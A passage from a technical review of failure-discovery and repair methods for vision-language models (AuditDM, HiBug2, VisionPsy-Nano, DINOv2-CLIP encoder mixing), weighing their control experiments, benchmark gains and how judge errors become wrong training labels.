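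The comparison model in this experiment learned only from the original data, which had about half as many examples, so some of the gain could come from the additional data or from the answers of the other VLMs in the ensemble. A small model can learn from a stronger model's answers even if the questions don't target its weaknesses.

The second experiment has a better control. Liu and colleagues collected 1.3 million images and trained an auditor to find weaknesses in Gemma3-4B. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on the resulting examples, then trained a new auditor against the improved model and repeated the process. For the control, they fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on the same images, with an untrained Gemma3-4B writing questions for images that had none:

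| Benchmark | Before | Control | AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
| MMTBench | 53.2 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| SEED-Bench | 65.7 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| MMStar | 46.1 | 45.6 | 52.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |

On average, the control gained 0.9 points on these seven benchmarks and AuditDM gained 5.6. On MME, an eighth benchmark with a different scale, the control's score fell from 1,376 to 1,322, while AuditDM's rose to 1,450. Additional training on the same images therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

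The control still doesn't isolate the effect of targeting weaknesses. Liu and colleagues don't state which model answered the control's questions. If Gemma3-4B answered them, the control was trained on that model's mistakes, while AuditDM's version was trained on an ensemble's answers. AuditDM also added generated images and combined questions from several auditors. A stricter control would be trained on the ensemble's answers to the same number of ordinary questions.

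The method is also expensive. Training one auditor took 29 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors, and generating the data took another 63 hours.

### Comparisons with the same amount of random data

Chen and colleagues compared targeted and random images directly. HiBug2 tagged a separate pool of images and selected those that belonged to the target model's worst slices. Other copies of the model received the same number of images, chosen either by the earlier HiBug or at random. The researchers measured performance on a test set that they had used neither to find the slices nor to select the images:

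| Task | Images added | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Estimating body poses | 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting objects | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

The values are averages over five runs. HiBug2 did best on every task, but the benefit of targeting varied widely. For bear classification, random images produced 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, or 63%. For object detection, they produced only 0.4 of 3.2 points, or about 13%. The bear classifier was trained on only about 5,000 images, so any additional images probably helped. Without the random control, a developer would have credited HiBug2 with the whole improvement on bears.

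*VisionPsy-Nano* (September 2026) includes a similar control for a small VLM. Its developers used a stronger VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, as a teacher that maintains a catalogue of the small model's weaknesses. They began with 13 suspected weaknesses, such as misreading numbers and failing to list every item in a picture. Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. A program samples images, favouring datasets on which the small model often fails but leaving some chance for the others.
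2. The teacher writes up to four questions per image that target weaknesses in the catalogue.
3. The small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers.
4. The teacher rewrites the catalogue, merging entries, changing their severity or adding new ones.

Over 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers and marked 78.3% as wrong or only partly right. It added 24 weaknesses to the catalogue, including confusing the rows of a table and producing gibberish in simple arithmetic. It had added all 24 by round 51 and found no more in the next 10,872 graded questions. The search had probably found most of the weaknesses this teacher could detect with these images, but it could have missed weaknesses that the teacher shares.

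For the repair, the developers grouped the weaknesses into six areas and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each. They then merged the copies by keeping the largest changes to the weights and averaging those that agreed in direction. The control fine-tuned other copies on random data of the same size. These are the results for the best copy of each kind, before merging:

| Area | Before | Random data | Targeted data |
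|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and text in images | 70.9 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| Visual perception | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 51.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions | 65.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

Training on targeted data gave better scores than training on random data in all four areas, but it clearly improved on the starting model only for documents. The targeted data also included explanations and questions written by the teacher. If the random data lacked these, part of the advantage could come from the explanations rather than from targeting weaknesses.

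Across 17 benchmarks, the whole training process raised the average score from 54.9 to 62.3. Two earlier stages of general training contributed 6.4 points of this gain, while training copies of the model on targeted data and merging them contributed 1.0. Most of the improvement therefore didn't come from failure discovery. The targeted data was used last, though, after the general data had provided the easier gains, so its small contribution doesn't show that it was useless.

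The training also made one failure worse. In a test with 395 prompts that required long answers, the original model got stuck repeating itself four times and the merged model 17 times. None of the 17 benchmarks revealed this, because their answers are too short. The developers then collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that got stuck repeating itself and one that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the second. Afterwards it got stuck only once.

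### Changing the encoder instead of the data

If the vision encoder drops a detail and its weights stay fixed, training the rest of the VLM on more examples can't recover that detail. *Eyes Wide Shut?* therefore tests a different remedy, which adds DINOv2 to LLaVA's CLIP encoder. The first version mixes the two encoders' features:

mixed features = α · CLIP + (1 − α) · DINOv2

The model uses only CLIP when α = 1 and only DINOv2 when α = 0. The researchers trained seven versions in the same way, so the differences between them aren't due to additional data. Increasing the DINOv2 share up to 75% improved the score on MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs. But LLaVA became worse at following instructions, with a sharp drop at 87.5%. CLIP's training on text probably makes its features easier for the language model to use.

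The second version keeps the visual tokens from both encoders separate and alternates them by their position in the image. According to *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the model then handled visual details better without getting worse at following instructions.

However, MMVP is a favourable test for this remedy because the researchers selected pairs of pictures that DINOv2 already distinguished by giving them different vectors. A fairer test would use pairs selected by a person or with a third encoder.

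### How judging errors become wrong labels

When a model is retrained on the failures found, a mistake by the judge produces a wrong training label as well as a false report, and the model may learn the mistake. For example, the detector in DASH often didn't count vans as cars. If pictures of vans entered the training set with the answer "no" to a question about cars, PaliGemma could learn that vans aren't cars. Such consistent errors are more harmful than the same number of scattered ones, because the model learns a rule from them.

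Augustin and colleagues found the object in 5.2% of the images they checked by hand. At that rate, about ten of the 200 negative images per object would contain it. To reduce this share, they used a training image only if both Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2-VL classified the object as absent. But this filter also removes real failures that either of those models shares with PaliGemma. The DASH-B images without the object are all failures that both models share, so the filter excludes the kind of image that makes up this half of the benchmark.

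AuditDM takes its training answers from an ensemble, and nearly a fifth of the disagreements in the manual check were not real failures. Training on a question that the picture can't answer rewards the model for guessing, and when the model's answer and the ensemble's are both acceptable, training penalises the model for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues filter the generated data before training, but they don't report how many bad labels remain.

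Their tests of each kind of generated data show where labels are least reliable. On science diagrams, new questions raised PaliGemma2-3B's score from 74.7% to 78.2%, while new pictures lowered it, probably because the generator couldn't draw accurate diagrams. On a task that requires drawing a box around a described object, new questions and new pictures both lowered the score because the ensemble couldn't supply accurate boxes. Edited pictures raised it from 73.4% to 74.6% because the researchers had removed edits that moved the object, so the original box was still correct.

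*VisionPsy-Nano* describes a stricter way of producing labels. If an image already has a trusted answer, the teacher may write an explanation or rephrase the question but can't change the answer. For new questions, the teacher has to answer several times from the image alone, and its answers have to match. This check removes unstable answers but not mistakes the teacher makes every time.

The same problem can affect the final test. Qwen3.6-27B wrote much of the small model's training data and also graded five of the 17 benchmarks, so it might accept mistakes that the small model had learned from it. The developers therefore had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-chat grade the answers as well. The small model's lead over its closest competitor was between 2.7 and 2.9 points with all three judges, so bias in Qwen3.6-27B's grading is unlikely to explain the lead.
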